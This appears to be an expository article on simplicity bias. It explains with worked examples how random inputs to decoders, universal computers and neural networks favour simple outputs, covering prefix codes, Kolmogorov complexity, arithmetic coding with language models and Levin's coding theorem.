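# Why random inputs yield simple outputs: simplicity bias in decoders, generators and neural networks

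## Random inputs, maps and simple outputs

Simplicity bias is the tendency of many systems to produce a given simple output far more often than a given complex one when their inputs are random. The inputs may be coin flips fed to a decoder, programs fed to a computer, or weights in a neural network. The idea grew out of algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded the field independently in the 1960s. Its results about random programs concern an idealised universal computer. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version that applies to ordinary computable systems. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists examples of simplicity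 bias, including protein and RNA shapes, financial time series, differential equations and deep neural networks.

Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, gives an example small enough to count. Two statements, a and b, can each be true or false. A logic rule on a and b gives a true or false answer for each of the four combinations, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules, including "a and b", "a or b", "copy a" and "always true". If we pick two rules at random, apply each to a and b, and then apply a third random rule to their two answers, the result is also a rule on a and b, so it must be one of the same 16.

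There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 ways to pick the three rules. If the 16 results were equally likely, each would come from 256 of those picks, or about 6%. Instead, "always true" and "always false" each come from 680 picks, or 17%, while "a or b" gets 5% and "copy a" gets 4%. Every rule had the same chance at every pick, so the uneven results are puzzling, and it is more puzzling that the surplus falls on the two plainest results.

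### Maps and output probabilities

A map is a fixed rule that turns each input into one output. In the logic example, the input is a choice of three rules and the output is the combined rule. In RNA folding, the input is a sequence of nucleotides and the output is the pattern of bonds in the folded molecule. A neural network's architecture is also a map if we treat the weights as the input and the function the network computes as the output. A network's "input" usually means the data it processes, such as an image, but in this map each input is a full set of weights and each output is the network's behaviour on all images.

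A map is many-to-one when several inputs give the same output. The logic example must be many-to-one because it has 4,096 inputs and only 16 outputs. Fink observes that most maps of practical interest are many-to-one, because many different sets of instructions produce the same function.

A uniform distribution gives every member of a set the same probability. With a uniform distribution over inputs, the output probability P(x) is a matter of counting:

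P(x) = (number of inputs that give x) / (number of all inputs).

For "always true", P(x) is 680/4,096. If the inputs are not equally likely, P(x) is the total probability of the inputs that give x. Network weights are one example, since programmers usually draw them from a bell-shaped distribution.

The expectation of 6% assumed instead that the distribution is uniform over outputs. The two assumptions are easy to confuse because both seem to express knowing nothing in particular about the system, but they can't both hold for the logic example. Someone who draws a slip from a hat holding the names of the 16 results will get "always true" 6% of the time, while someone who draws the three rules will get it 17% of the time. Which assumption applies depends on how the outputs were produced. Dingle and colleagues describe equal output probabilities as the naive expectation for a map whose details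 are unknown, and much of the surprise in this subject comes from applying that expectation to a process that draws inputs.

The two assumptions agree when the map is one-to-one, because each output then has exactly one input and a uniform input gives a uniform output. Louis, in *‘Simplicity bias’ in science*, illustrates this with monkeys at a typewriter. On a machine with N keys, any particular text of K characters has probability 1/N^K, so the monkeys are as likely to type *Hamlet* as any other text of the same length. If the monkeys instead type into a computer that runs what they type as a program, the 22 characters of `Print "0011" 250 times` produce a text of 1,000 characters. The chance of hitting those 22 keys in order is 1/N^22, far larger than the 1/N^1000 chance of typing the same text on the typewriter. This difference comes from the map, since the distribution over keystrokes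 is the same in both cases.

A map must be many-to-one to produce bias from uniform inputs, but not every many-to-one map does. For example, a map that deletes the last two of four bits produces each of its four possible outputs from exactly four inputs, so the outputs are equally likely. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) found something similar in binary strings produced by repeating a simple numerical formula with an adjustable parameter. When the parameter was held at 4.0, where the behaviour is chaotic, the strings were roughly equally likely, so there was no bias towards simple ones. When the parameter was drawn from its whole range, some strings were far more probable than others.

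Bias also need not favour simple outputs. Suppose we swap two labels in the logic example, so that the machine outputs "exactly one of a and b" whenever the result is "always true", and vice versa. The 16 probabilities, and so the amount of bias, stay the same, but one of the two large shares now belongs to a more complicated rule. An explanation of simplicity bias therefore has to cover both why the inputs spread unevenly over the outputs and why the large shares go to outputs that are simple by some independent standard. Both parts use ideas from the theory of codes.

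### Bits, codewords and the Kraft inequality

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1, and each flip of a fair coin gives one. Each bit halves the chance of a match, so L flips match a particular string of L bits with probability 2^−L. That is 1/8 for three bits and about one in a thousand for ten. Conversely, a probability P corresponds to −log₂ P bits. An output with probability 1/16 corresponds to 4 bits, and "always true", at 17%, to about 2.6. If two outputs differ by ten bits on this scale, the one with fewer bits is about a thousand times as likely as the other.

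The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) define a code from the decoding side, as a mapping from a set of binary strings, the codewords, to a set of objects. A decoder is thus a map in the sense used above, with codewords as its inputs. For studying bias, the interesting codes have codewords of different lengths, unlike fixed-length codes such as ASCII, which use the same number of bits for every character.

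When codewords differ in length, it can be unclear where one stops and the next starts. If the codewords for three objects are 0, 1 and 01, then the bits 01 could stand for the third object or for the first followed by the second. A prefix code avoids this because no codeword is the beginning of another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for the numbers 1 to 4. The sequence 1, 4, 2, 1 then becomes 0111100, which can only be read from left to right as 0, 111, 10, 0.

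| Object | Codeword | Length L | 2^−L | Share of the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 3 | 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| 4 | 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7/8 to 1 |

The last two columns lead to the main fact about prefix codes, the Kraft inequality, named after L. G. Kraft. If a prefix code has codewords of lengths L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, then

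2^−L₁ + 2^−L₂ + 2^−L₃ + … ≤ 1.

To see why, we can read an endless run of coin flips as the binary digits after the point of a number between 0 and 1. All runs that begin with the codeword 10 lie between 1/2 and 3/4, an interval of length 2^−2. A codeword of length L likewise takes up an interval of length 2^−L. Two intervals could overlap only if some run began with both codewords, but then the longer codeword would begin with the shorter one, which a prefix code forbids. Since the intervals don't overlap and all lie between 0 and 1, their lengths add up to at most 1.

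Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, there is a prefix code with exactly those lengths. One way to build it is to lay the stretches end to end, longest first, and read off the codewords. The inequality therefore limits how many codewords can be short. A one-bit codeword takes up half of the allowed total of 1. Lengths 1, 1 and 2 would need 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4, which is more than 1, so no prefix code has them. A designer who wants short codewords for some objects has to accept long ones for others, and if there are a great many others, nearly all of their codewords must be long.

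When the sum is exactly 1, as in the table, there is no room for another codeword, and the numbers 2^−L form a probability distribution. Grünwald and Vitányi caution that this is a formal correspondence. A person who uses the code may hardly ever send the number 1, even though its codeword is the shortest. The 1/2 in the table is the chance that fair coin flips, fed to the decoder, begin with the codeword 0, not how often anyone sends the number 1.

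Using only prefix codes does not limit the available code lengths. Any code whose messages have only one possible reading obeys the same inequality, so a prefix code with the same lengths can always replace it. However, encoding an arbitrary string so that its end can be recognized takes extra bits. A crude method is to write one 1 for each bit of the string, then a 0, then the string itself, which turns 32 bits into 65. A better method encodes only the string's length this way and then adds the string, which brings the total down to about 43. Its overhead grows with the logarithm of the length, so for long strings it is small relative to the string.

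### Kolmogorov complexity

A code like the one in the table covers a fixed list of objects, and whoever writes the list chooses which objects get short codewords. To call an output simple in itself, we need a decoder that isn't tailored to it. Algorithmic information theory uses a universal computer, which can carry out any computation given the right program, and treats its programs as the codewords. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a chosen universal machine whose programs form a prefix code.

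Compare two strings of 32 bits:

`01010101010101010101010101010101`

`10011010111100100010111001000111`

The short instruction "print 01 sixteen times" produces the first string. The second has no visible rule, and the shortest program we can find for it may be one that contains the whole string and prints it. In *Randomness and Mathematical Proof*, Chaitin (1975) gave readers of *Scientific American* a similar pair of 20-digit series and remarked that anyone could confidently predict how the first would continue.

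The contrast is much greater for longer strings. To print 32 million bits of the first pattern, the program needs only a larger number in place of sixteen, so its length grows roughly as the logarithm of the output's length. A patternless string of 32 million bits needs a program of about 32 million bits. The first n binary digits of π look as disorderly as coin flips, but Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that their complexity also grows only logarithmically, since a fixed program can compute them.

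Most strings are complex because there are few short programs. Fewer than 2^m bit strings are shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2^m objects can have programs that short. Fewer than one in a thousand 32-bit strings therefore have a complexity below 22 bits, whichever universal machine one chooses. So 32 flips of a fair coin will almost always give a string with little or no pattern. But the patterned string above and the irregular one are equally likely, each with probability 2^−32, or about one in 4.3 billion. As with the typewriter, the map is one-to-one when the coin flips themselves are the output, so it favours no string. The probabilities can differ only when the flips go into a machine that treats them as instructions.

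There are two obstacles to using K(x) directly. First, its value depends on the choice of universal machine. The difference is at most a constant, but that constant matters for strings as short as 32 bits. Second, no program can compute K(x) for every x. If one existed, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a threshold, say a trillion bits. The second program would be only a few lines longer than the first, so for a large enough threshold it would be far shorter than the threshold. It would then be a short program for a string that has no short program, which is a contradiction. Any compressed file together with its decompressor gives an upper limit on K(x), because the two form a program for the original, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program exists. In practice, researchers use an approximate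 complexity, K̃(x), usually obtained from a compression algorithm.

### The order of the questions

To predict what a particular generator will produce, we first need its output probabilities. The easiest example is a decoder with a known list of codewords, because the codeword lengths determine these probabilities. A universal computer is harder to analyze because many programs of different lengths can print the same string.

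The probabilities of single outputs do not show what a typical output looks like. In the logic example, "always true" and "always false" are the most likely results, yet together they make up only a third of the 4,096 picks. Dingle and colleagues point out that a simple output can be exponentially more likely than a complex one while complex outputs are still more common overall, because there may be so many more of them.

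Because K(x) can't be computed, any test also needs a computable measure of simplicity, and the choice of measure can affect the result. Given a measure, one can predict how steeply a map's output probabilities should fall as complexity rises, then sample the map to check the prediction.

Neural networks come last because explaining them requires all of the ideas above and also an account of training. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that the map from weights to functions is many-to-one and that, with random weights, the probabilities of different functions vary by orders of magnitude, with simple functions the most probable. In the networks people use, however, the weights are not random, because a training procedure has adjusted them step by step to fit data. Researchers disagree about how much of the bias found with random weights remains after training.

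## Working out what a decoder produces from random bits

The prefix code in the previous section's table has the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Call the four outputs A, B, C and D. The decoder reads bits from left to right until they match a codeword, prints the corresponding output and stops. Suppose each bit comes from a fair coin flip. The first bit is 0 half the time, so the decoder prints A with probability 1/2. It prints B if the first two bits are 1 and then 0, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. C and D each require three particular bits, so each has probability 1/8. A therefore turns up four times as often as D, even though the coin is fair and nothing in the decoder is random.

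Counting inputs gives the same answer. Suppose we always supply three bits, which is enough for the longest codeword. There are eight possible inputs:

| Input | Bits the decoder reads | Bits left over | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 00 | A |
| 001 | 0 | 01 | A |
| 010 | 0 | 10 | A |
| 011 | 0 | 11 | A |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | B |
| 101 | 10 | 1 | B |
| 110 | 110 | none | C |
| 111 | 111 | none | D |

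Four of the eight inputs begin with 0, and the decoder prints A for all four because it stops after the first bit, so the last two bits can take any values. It reads two bits to print B, which leaves one bit unread, so two inputs produce B. It reads all three bits to print C or D, so only one input produces each.

The count works for any input length. If inputs have n bits and a codeword has L bits, then n − L bits are left over, so 2^(n−L) of the 2^n inputs begin with that codeword, a fraction of 2^−L. With ten-bit inputs, for example, A gets 512 of the 1,024 inputs and D gets 128. The codeword-length argument is that a shorter codeword fixes fewer bits of the input, and each bit left free doubles the number of inputs that lead to its output.

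The bias compounds if the decoder keeps going after its first output. For example, it reads the flips 0100111 as 0, 10, 0, 111 and prints ABAD. The four codewords total seven bits, so the chance that a run of flips begins this way is 2^−7, or 1/128. AAAA has a chance of 1/16 and DDDD a chance of 1/4,096, so AAAA is 256 times as likely as DDDD, while a single A is only four times as likely as a single D.

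This argument depends on the coin being fair. If the coin gives 1 nine times out of ten, A has probability 0.1 and D has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, so D is the most likely output even though its codeword is one of the longest. Anyone applying the argument to a real generator therefore has to check how its inputs are drawn as well as how long its codewords are.

### One short codeword or many long ones

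Some decoders have several codewords for the same output. The general rule is

P(x) = the sum of 2^−L(c) over all codewords c that decode to x,

where L(c) is the length of c in bits. We can simply add the terms because a run of flips can't begin with two different codewords of a prefix code.

Under this rule, an output can be probable because it has one short codeword or because it has many long ones. An output with a single 10-bit codeword has probability 2^−10. An output with 1,024 codewords of 20 bits each has the same probability, because 2^10 × 2^−20 = 2^−10. Considering only the shortest codeword would make the second output seem about a thousand times less likely than the first.

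Both sources appear in a method that Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao published in 1976 for generating any chosen probabilities from coin flips. FizzBee's *Knuth-Yao Sampling Algorithm for Random Variate Generation*, a page of documentation for a software tool, uses three outputs with probabilities 0.4375, 0.40625 and 0.15625. In binary these are 0.01110, 0.01101 and 0.00101. Each 1 in the binary expansion calls for one codeword: a 1 in the second place after the point means a codeword of two bits, a 1 in the third place means a codeword of three bits, and so on. One set of codewords that fits is this:

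| Output | Codewords | Sum of 2^−L |
|---|---|---|
| First | 00, 100, 1110 | 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.4375 |
| Second | 01, 101, 11110 | 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 0.40625 |
| Third | 110, 11111 | 1/8 + 1/32 = 0.15625 |

The shortest codewords for the first two outputs are the same length, so the difference in the outputs' probabilities comes entirely from longer codewords. Knuth and Yao proved that no other method needs fewer flips on average than this one, which needs about 2.7 here.

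The distinction between the two sources depends on when we consider the decoder to have stopped reading. If the decoder in the first example had to read all three bits before printing anything, A would have four three-bit codewords instead of a single one-bit codeword, but its probability would still be 1/2.

The logic example from the previous section has the same ambiguity. Picking one of 16 rules takes four bits, so each of the 4,096 ways to pick three is a codeword of 12 bits, and 680 of them produce "always true". But in 256 of those 680, the third rule is itself "always true", so the eight bits that chose the other two rules make no difference. We could also describe those 256 picks as one codeword of four bits. Both descriptions give the same probabilities, as long as we count every input once. The choice does matter for explanation, because bits that a map reads but that don't affect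 its output work just like bits it never reads, and a neural network may have many weights of that kind.

If the terms 2^−L for all the codewords add up to less than 1, some runs of flips match no codeword, and the output probabilities depend on what the decoder does with those runs. For example, if three outputs have the codewords 00, 01 and 10, the flips 11 match nothing. If the decoder discards them and starts again, each output has probability 1/3. In general, discarding unmatched flips divides every 2^−L by the sum of these terms, so the ratios between the output probabilities don't change.

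*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses a different rule, which assigns an unmatched string to a neighbouring output in the code's order. In the example, the flips 11 and 10 then both produce the third output, so its probability rises to 1/2 while the other two stay at 1/4. Under this rule P(x) is at least 2^−L but can be well above it, and some of the bias may come from the error handling alone.

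### Getting a distribution back out of its code

So far we have started with the codewords and worked out the probabilities from them. Designers of compression software usually start instead with an estimate of how often each message occurs, then give the common messages short codewords.

Let p(x) be the estimated probability of x. The ideal codeword length is L = −log₂ p(x) bits, because then 2^−L is exactly p(x). Codewords have whole numbers of bits, so the designer has to round unless every p(x) is a power of 1/2. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (Landsman, 2026) describes a construction by Claude Shannon that rounds every length up. It sorts the outputs by decreasing probability, adds up the probabilities of all the outputs before x, and writes the total in binary. The first digits after the point, up to the rounded length, form the codeword for x.

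For probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the ideal lengths are 1, about 1.74 and about 2.32 bits, which round up to 1, 2 and 3. The running totals before each output are 0, 0.5 and 0.8, and taking the first 1, 2 and 3 binary digits after the point gives the codewords 0, 10 and 110. If we feed random bits to this decoder and discard the unmatched 111, the three outputs have probabilities of about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, which are in the right order and roughly the right size.

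Rounding up adds less than one bit to the length L of any codeword, so 2^−L lies between half of p(x) and p(x). Discarding unmatched flips can at most double this probability. A Shannon code fed random bits therefore produces each x with a probability within a factor of two of p(x). If codewords stand for long messages instead of single letters, rounding happens only once per message, so the error per letter approaches zero as the messages get longer.

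A code that is good on average gives a weaker guarantee. The entropy of a source is the average of −log₂ p(x) over its messages. By Shannon's noiseless coding theorem (stated by Landsman), no prefix code for the source has an average codeword length below the entropy. When every run of flips matches some codeword, the excess of the average length over the entropy is the average of log₂(p(x)/2^−L), a standard measure of how far the decoder's output distribution is from p. If the excess is small, the two distributions must agree closely on common messages. But a message that occurs once in a million contributes almost nothing to the average, so its codeword could be ten bits too long, and its probability under random bits a thousand times too low, with no noticeable effect on compressed file sizes.

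Given random bits, a decoder reproduces the probability estimate built into its code, which may be wrong. Its output reflects what the designer expected, or what the training data contained if a learning algorithm made the estimate.

### A language model as a decoder

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a text gives the model's probability for the whole text. There are far too many possible texts to list with their codewords, but arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, works out a text's codeword one token at a time.

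*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates arithmetic coding with the word "AIXI" and a three-letter alphabet. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to the model's probabilities. A has probability 0.45, so it gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The encoder then divides that interval among the possible second letters, using the model's probabilities for what follows A. The letter I has probability 0.6 there and gets the interval from 0.09 to 0.36, whose length is the probability of "AI", 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. After two more letters, the encoder finds a short string of bits such that every number whose binary digits begin with that string lies inside the final interval. For "AIXI", the string is 0101010.

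Decoding retraces these steps. The decoder reads the incoming bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. It finds the stretch that contains this number and prints the corresponding first letter. It then divides that stretch using the model's probabilities for the second letter and repeats the process.

Now suppose that the incoming bits are coin flips. The number they spell out is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that it lands in a given stretch equals the stretch's length. It lands in A's stretch with probability 0.45. If it does, the probability that it lies between 0.09 and 0.36, making I the next token, is 0.27/0.45 = 0.6. Each token, and therefore each complete text, comes out with exactly its probability under the model, so decoding random bits produces samples from the language model.

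This fits the general rule, because the decoder can print A as soon as the flips guarantee that the number is below 0.45. The flips 00 are enough, since every number that begins with them is below 0.25. So are 010, 0110, 0111000 and infinitely many longer strings. Their probabilities are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/128 and so on, which add up to 0.45. An encoder needs only one codeword for each text, and Mazor and colleagues show that it can be chosen to be at most two bits longer than −log₂ of the text's probability. That codeword alone accounts for at least a quarter of the text's probability under random bits. The rest comes from other, mostly longer strings that decode to the same text.

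Programs that generate text already do something close to this. As *Arithmetic Sampling* (2022) points out, the usual way to sample from a list of probabilities is to give each item a segment of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to its probability, then draw a random number in that range and pick the item whose segment contains it. Ordinary text generation draws a new random number for each token, while an arithmetic decoder uses one very long random number for the whole text.

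Real decoders can't store numbers with endless digits. According to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), a practical implementation rounds the boundaries between the stretches to a fixed number of bits, so the samples come from a slightly rounded version of the model. Delétang and colleagues call the resulting loss of compression negligible for 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

"Language Modeling Is Compression" also tried the reverse, turning the standard file compressor gzip into a generator. Decompressing random bits would almost always fail, because a valid gzip file has to begin with particular bytes. Instead, the method appended each possible next byte to a piece of data and measured how much longer the compressed file became. A byte that added k bits got a weight of 2^−k. Given the left half of each row of a photograph, gzip continued the rows with much noisier pixels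 than the large language model Chinchilla 70B did, although the language model's continuations also got worse towards the right-hand edge.

Gzip saves space by replacing repeated strings of several bytes with short references, so a test that covers only the next byte often misses the saving.

Mazor and colleagues proved that a compressor can be turned into an equally good next-token model if it preserves alphabetical order, so that texts that come earlier alphabetically get codewords that come earlier too. Arithmetic coding does this, but many compressors don't. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, the conversion can fail badly for those compressors. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and if they exist, there is a source that has a perfect compressor but that every efficient next-token model predicts poorly, with a loss that grows in proportion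 to the length of the text.

The codeword-length argument still holds here. Because the compressor's average codeword length equals the entropy, an output with a codeword of length L has probability 2^−L under the source, and decoding coin flips reproduces the source's distribution exactly. But calculating the probability of the next token from the code is infeasible. So it may be easy to run a generator on random bits but very hard to compute the probabilities of its outputs.

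### Cheap outputs and simple outputs

The argument so far uses only the lengths of the codewords, so it would still hold if A were an entire book and D were a single character.

To see what this means for simplicity, let the four outputs be strings of 32 bits with less and less pattern. A is 01 repeated sixteen times, B is 0110 repeated eight times, and C is 10011010 repeated four times. D is the irregular string from the previous section, 10011010111100100010111001000111. Here are three codes for them:

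| Output | Original code | P | Relabelled code | P | Fixed-length code | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 111 | 1/8 | 00 | 1/4 |
| B | 10 | 1/4 | 110 | 1/8 | 01 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 1/8 | 10 | 1/4 | 10 | 1/4 |
| D | 111 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 11 | 1/4 |

The original code has a simplicity bias. The relabelled code uses the same four codewords and is just as biased, but half of all random inputs produce the irregular string and only an eighth produce the most regular one. The fixed-length code has no bias because every codeword leaves the same number of bits over.

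All three are valid prefix codes, because the Kraft inequality restricts only the list of lengths. As Landsman states it, the lengths can be assigned to the items in any order. There are 24 ways to assign the original code's four codewords to A, B, C and D. If we chose one at random, each output's probability, including that of the irregular string, would average 1/4.

When all codewords have the same length, the outputs are equally likely only if each has the same number of codewords. If 00 and 01 both decoded to D, for example, D would have probability 1/2 although every codeword has two bits. In the logic example, every codeword has 12 bits, but some outputs have more codewords than others, so the outputs are not equally likely.

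A designer would build the relabelled code for a source that often sends D, because compressors give short codewords to frequent strings, whether or not those strings are simple. If a company's messages all end with the same irregular serial number, a good compressor for those messages will give the serial number a short codeword.

Delétang and colleagues trained a small language model with 3.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text and used it with an arithmetic coder to compress several kinds of data. It shrank Wikipedia text to 17% of its original size, but expanded small patches of photographs to 216% and random noise to 224%. The photographs clearly have patterns, since PNG, an ordinary image format, compressed the same data to about 59%, but this model handled them almost as badly as noise. If we fed random bits to the decoder, we would expect something like Wikipedia text, and a given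 photograph would be much less likely to appear than if we flipped a coin for every bit of the image.

Even when a code gives regular data short codewords, the size of the decoder matters. Chinchilla 70B compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, but with the model's parameters included, the total was about 140 times the size of the original text. A short codeword for a text may therefore mean that the text is simple, or that the decoder already contains most of the information needed to print it. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this ambiguity because the program must include any necessary information that the chosen universal machine lacks.

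The codeword-length argument proves a bias towards outputs that have one short codeword or many longer ones. This is a simplicity bias only if those outputs are also the simple ones. For a particular decoder, we could check this by reading its list of codewords. A general result needs a reason why the favoured outputs should be simple, and the leading candidate is to use a universal machine as the decoder, so that the codewords are programs.

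## Replacing the decoder with a universal computer

The relabelled code in the previous section produced an irregular 32-bit string half the time. Its decoder held the string in a table, so the random input had to supply only one bit. Suppose instead that the decoder starts with no table and the input has to describe any table the decoder uses. An input that produces the irregular string through the relabelled code must first spell out the string's 32 bits, so the one-bit codeword saves nothing. The instruction "print 01 sixteen times" needs no table, so it keeps its advantage.

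A universal computer can imitate any other decoder, because its inputs are programs, and a program can describe the decoder and then supply a codeword for it. Ray Solomonoff introduced random programs on such a machine in 1964 to predict how a sequence of symbols continues. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, can compare rival explanations of the symbols seen so far, but it needs a prior, a probability for each explanation before any symbols arrive. Solomonoff counted every program as a possible explanation and gave a program of L bits the weight 2^−L, the chance that L coin flips produce it.

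Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, connect this choice with two old maxims. Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation, and a principle of Epicurus keeps every explanation that fits. Solomonoff followed both, so he added up the weights of all programs that produce the data instead of keeping only the shortest. The result is the algorithmic probability of x:

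P(x) = the sum of 2^−L(p) over all programs p that print x and halt,

where L(p) is the length of p in bits. This is the general rule for decoders with programs in place of codewords. Solomonoff's own version counts programs whose output merely begins with x, which suits a sequence that hasn't ended yet.

We can add the terms only if the programs form a prefix code. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, explains how the machine's way of reading guarantees this. The machine reads its input from left to right and can't go back. After each bit it halts, reads another bit or computes forever. If it halts after reading 0110, it never reads a fifth bit, so 0110 can't be the start of a longer program. Because some random inputs make the machine run forever, the probabilities of all the outputs add up to less than 1.

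Bloem also describes the universal machine as a mixture of all other machines. It reads a description of a machine from the start of its input, then runs that machine on the remaining bits. If a decoder takes 30 bits to describe, coin flips produce that description with probability 2^−30. The universal machine therefore produces each of the decoder's outputs with at least 2^−30 times the probability that the decoder does. The same holds for every other decoder, with a factor that depends on the length of its description.

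### A monkey at a programming console

The typewriter comparison from the first section shows how the number of characters a monkey must type to produce a patterned text changes with the text's length. Suppose the monkey must produce n digits of the pattern 010101…, and a program that prints them takes 20 characters plus the decimal digits of n.

| Digits wanted, n | Keystrokes to type the digits | Keystrokes to type the program |
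|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 22 |
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 27 |

On a keyboard with 50 keys, each extra keystroke divides the chance of success by 50. For ten digits, the typewriter is 50^12 times more likely to succeed than the console. For a thousand digits, the console is 50^976 times more likely to succeed. The fixed 20 characters matter less as n grows.

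A number can have a short program even if its digits show no visible pattern. In *Surprising preference for simplicity found in common model*, a 2018 news article on his work with Dingle and Camargo, Louis mentions a 133-character C program that prints the first 15,000 digits of π. If a number has no short program, the monkey can do no better than type a print command followed by the number itself, which takes a few more keystrokes than typing the number on a typewriter.

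Comparing one short program with direct typing leaves out all the other programs that print the same text. There are infinitely many, since a programmer can always add instructions that have no effect. Each long program is improbable, but together the long programs might make up most of P(x). In that case, an output with no short program could still be very likely.

### The coding theorem

Leonid Levin's coding theorem excludes that possibility. For a given universal machine there is a constant c, the same for every output x, such that

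2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^c × 2^−K(x).

The lower bound follows from the definition of K(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x. That program contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum, and the other programs can only add to it.

For the upper bound, we have to show that whenever P(x) is large, x has a short program. The proof constructs such a program, starting by approximating P(x) from below. We run all programs in turns, one step of the first program, then two steps of each of the first two, then three steps of each of the first three, and so on, so that a program that never halts doesn't keep the others from running. Whenever a program of length L halts and prints x, we add 2^−L to a running estimate for x. The estimate never decreases, and it approaches P(x) as we keep running the programs.

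Meanwhile, we build a new prefix code for the outputs. Each time the estimate for x rises above a new threshold 2^−k, we request a codeword of length k + 1 for x. If the estimate passes several thresholds at once, we make a single request, for the largest threshold.

If an output has exactly 1,024 programs, each 20 bits long, then P(x) is 2^−10. The previous section used a decoder with the same numbers.

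| Programs found so far | Running estimate | Largest threshold passed | Codeword requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2^−20 | 2^−21 | 22 bits |
| 2 | 2 × 2^−20 | 2^−20 | 21 bits |
| 3 | 3 × 2^−20 | 2^−19 | 20 bits |
| 5 | 5 × 2^−20 | 2^−18 | 19 bits |
| … | … | … | … |
| 513 | 513 × 2^−20 | 2^−11 | 12 bits |

The estimate reaches 2^−10 but never exceeds it, so no further request follows. The output now has codewords of every length from 22 bits down to 12.

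By the Kraft inequality, all these requests fit into one prefix code if the terms 2^−length add up to at most 1. The requests for a single output have different lengths, so each term is at most half of the next larger one, and their sum is less than twice the largest term. If the last threshold the estimate passed was 2^−k, the largest term is 2^−(k+1), so the sum is less than 2^−k. It is also less than P(x), because the estimate exceeded 2^−k. Adding over all outputs gives a total below the sum of all the P(x), which is at most 1.

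In the first section, we could sort the list of lengths before building the code. Here the requests arrive one at a time, in an order we can't foresee, and we have to assign each codeword immediately. We therefore keep the unused part of the line from 0 to 1 as separate stretches whose lengths are all different powers of 1/2. To meet a request for a stretch of length 2^−L, we take the shortest free stretch that is long enough and halve it until one piece has the right length. The leftover pieces differ in length from one another and from the other free stretches. A request could fail only if every free stretch were shorter than 2^−L. Because their lengths are different powers of 1/2, the free stretches would then add up to less than 2^−L, so the requests would total more than 1, which we have just excluded.

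The short program for x now has two parts. The first is a fixed program that carries out the search and assigns the codewords, and the second is the shortest codeword assigned to x. The machine repeats the search until the codeword appears, then prints the output it belongs to. The last threshold 2^−k passed by the estimate is at least half of P(x), so the codeword has at most −log₂ P(x) + 2 bits. If the fixed part has s bits, then

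K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + 2 + s,

which is the upper bound with c = 2 + s.

If many long programs print x, a short one does too. The key step, as stated in *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (Banerjee, 2026), is that if k programs of length n print x, some program of length n − log₂ k, plus a constant, also prints it. For example, if 2^500 programs of 1,000 bits print x, so does a program of about 500 bits plus the constant. An ordinary decoder need not have a shorter codeword. The decoder in the previous section could have 1,024 codewords of 20 bits for an output and none shorter, because it cannot search through its own codewords. On a universal machine, a program can use the fact that many programs print x.

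Genewein and colleagues write that 2^−K(x) is often close to the full sum. The search and the Kraft inequality limit the total contribution of longer programs. The reason the paper gives, that these contributions shrink exponentially, isn't sufficient alone because the number of longer programs can grow just as fast.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), a paper on control systems, uses Bayes's rule to calculate how likely it is that a particular program printed an observed output x. For a program p that prints x, this probability is 2^−L(p) divided by P(x). By the coding theorem, it is at least 2^−c for a shortest such program, however complex x is. A program ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely to be the source.

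### Where the unknown constants enter

K(x) and P(x) both depend on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits that dependence. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant d such that the complexities K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most d bits for every x. The proof uses a program that makes U imitate V. Putting that program in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) exceeds K_V(x) by at most the length of the imitation program. Exchanging U and V gives the bound in the other direction.

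Any prediction from the theory therefore includes two constants. One is the c of the coding theorem, which includes the length of the search program. The other is d, which arises when we compute complexity on one machine but the outputs come from another. Both are measured in bits, so they act on probabilities as multiplicative factors, and 20 bits corresponds to a factor of about a million.

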